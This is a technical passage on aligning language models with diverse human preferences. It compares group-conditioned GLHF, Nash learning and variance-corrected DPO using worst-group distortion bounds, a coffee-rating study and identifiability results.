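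where κ is the worst-case distortion, 2.53 at a choice sharpness of b = 5. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit lets the policy always give it, Res is zero and GLHF does at least as well as the group's best lottery. If nine members in ten value A at 1 and B at 0, and the tenth has the opposite preferences, then W* is 0.9 and Res is 0.1, so the distortion is at most 1.21.

A tight KL limit weakens this result. With a uniform reference policy over four responses and a KL limit of 0.5, even a unanimous group can get its favourite response at most 73% of the time.

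A policy can have a good average for every group and still give some people nothing. Suppose three kinds of user are equally common, and all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second kind achieves half of the possible utility in each group but only a third in the whole population. Developers can extend the guarantee to the whole population by adding a group that contains everyone.

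### Ratings of four coffees

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Of the 3,744 people who rated all four, they set 375 aside to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for training and testing. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. The higher-rated coffee always won, and ties were settled at random. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. They randomly divided the respondents into ten equal parts, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth, using each part once as the test set. They did this for ten random partitions, with 50 training runs per split.

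In each run, they took the distortion of whichever group did worst, and averaged it over all runs.

| Method | Policy | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | Depends on the user's groups | 1.08 |
| GLHF with one group | Shared | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | Shared | 1.28 |
| No training | Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the group gets about 78% of the utility of its own best lottery, and 1.08 means about 93%. The difference between GLHF and Nash learning is 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25. Comparing the two versions of GLHF is more informative, because they use the same algorithm and differ only in whether it is given the groups.

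In the last row, the untrained baseline of giving everyone a random coffee was better for the worst-off group than either shared policy, and GLHF improved on it by only 0.04. Most of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning therefore came from avoiding the harm of shared training. Shared training did raise average utility in the population, but it lowered utility for several groups, as it did for the minority in the A/B example.

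Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory. They had looked at the data before choosing the groups, and they deliberately included three groups whose tastes ran against those of the whole sample. The theory doesn't explain the result. At this sample size, the bound on the margin for people aged 45 or over is above 2, although a margin can't exceed 1. The bound on distortion is infinite when people always pick the coffee they rated higher. With noisier choices, at b = 4, the distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

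The study uses real people's ratings to measure how far a shared policy leaves each group below the best lottery for that group, which the language-model experiments did not measure. A parallel study with six answers to a science question gave similar results, 1.07 against 1.36, but its ratings came from Claude Haiku 4.5 playing sixteen personas.

### Several comparisons from each person

Labels don't have to name a group. Even knowing that two comparisons came from the same person removes one of the impossibilities that Shirali and colleagues prove. From anonymous comparisons, no method that minimizes an average loss can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between people. With two comparisons per person, developers can estimate how much people's choice probabilities vary, because that variance is the chance that one person picks y both times minus the square of the chance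 that she picks it once. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an approximate variance V for the reward differences. Shirali and colleagues use it to correct DPO with the approximation

p ≈ σ(Δ) + ½·σ″(Δ)·V,

where p is the pooled choice probability and Δ the average reward difference.

In a small simulation with three equally common types of user, the average reward had two peaks with a dip between them. Standard DPO favoured the responses in the dip, while the corrected version favoured those at the peaks.

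The correction can also make the result worse. In the earlier example, 80% of the comparisons come from people who prefer A by 1 and 20% from people who prefer B by 6. The average reward favours B, but the correction increases A's lead from 0.34 to 0.55 (taking the solution nearest the uncorrected one). It accounts for the variance in people's preferences but not the skew, and it estimates the variance V as 1.6 when the true value is 7.84.

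Two comparisons of the same pair by each annotator are also too few to distinguish the mirror-image populations that made the average reward unlearnable. In both populations, an annotator picks A twice with probability 31.2%. Three comparisons are enough, because she picks A all three times with probability 19.5% in the population where B is better on average and 24.1% in the one where A is better. In general, 2K − 1 comparisons of one pair by each annotator are enough to identify K types with different choice probabilities, along with their shares.

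If someone from every type labels every pair, developers can learn the average reward exactly, even with a direct method like DPO. Among the pairs on which all types agree, the log-odds that they all chose y rather than y′ equal the sum of their reward differences. A rescaled DPO loss fitted to those pairs alone therefore recovers the policy that is optimal for the average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss that recovers this policy must ignore the pairs on which people disagree, provided that the loss depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference. This can discard most of the data, since two types with reward differences of +2 and −2 agree on 21% of their comparisons, and ten indifferent types agree on 0.2%.

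When Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on simulated preferences, the rescaled loss raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the discarded labels. Fitting a separate reward to each type and averaging the rewards uses all the data, but requires training and storing more models.

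### When the group is unknown

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that methods like these generally need group labels, while real group identities are often implicit or unobservable. GLHF needs the user's groups both during training and for every answer. Developers might infer them from settings or earlier conversations, but a user may not want to reveal her group or may reject the one assigned to her.

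Group labels that are mostly correct still help. Suppose that in the A/B example the system correctly labels 90% of the annotators and 90% of the users in each group, and developers train one policy for each label.

| Group | Loss if labelled correctly | Loss if labelled wrongly | Average loss | Loss under the pooled policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.184 | 1.443 | 0.310 | 0.999 |
| Majority | 0.002 | 0.770 | 0.079 | 0.085 |

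Both groups gain on average, but anyone with the wrong label does worse than under the pooled policy. Even minority members with the correct label lose something, because 31% of the people with that label belong to the majority.

Kim and colleagues try to do without group labels. They assume that each annotator has a fixed ranking, and group annotators by their favourite response. Comparisons can't determine the exact sizes of these groups. If half of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair is tied. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But A is the favourite of half the annotators in the first population and of nobody in the second. Comparisons do set an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone whose favourite is A picks it in every comparison that includes it, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate.

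The method works out which group shares are possible and builds a policy that gives each response roughly in proportion to the share of the group that favours it. It also limits how often a group can get its favourite by misreporting its preferences. The policy is still shared by all groups, so the floor applies. In the A/B example without a KL penalty, giving B a fifth of the time lowers the minority's loss from 2 to 1.6 and raises the majority's from 0 to 0.4.

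### Divided groups and common answers

Knowing an annotator's group helps little if the group's members disagree. Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement within demographic groups, so a policy trained for women or for conservatives may suit many of them badly. Developers can define groups by people's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, or split them more finely. But finer groups are smaller, and dividing a group into ten equal parts multiplies the main term of GLHF's error by about 3.2.

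For some questions, everyone should get the same answer. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a shared policy may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. GLHF has no such standard. In the science-question study, two of the six answers were false, and if a group had rated a false answer highest, the algorithm would have learned to give that answer to the group more often.

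Developers can condition on the group for some prompts and use one policy for the rest, but the conflict between groups remains on the shared prompts. If a tenth of all prompts are like the A/B example and need a common answer, and each group has its own policy for the others, the minority loses 0.999 on each shared prompt under the pooled policy, or 0.10 on average across all prompts.
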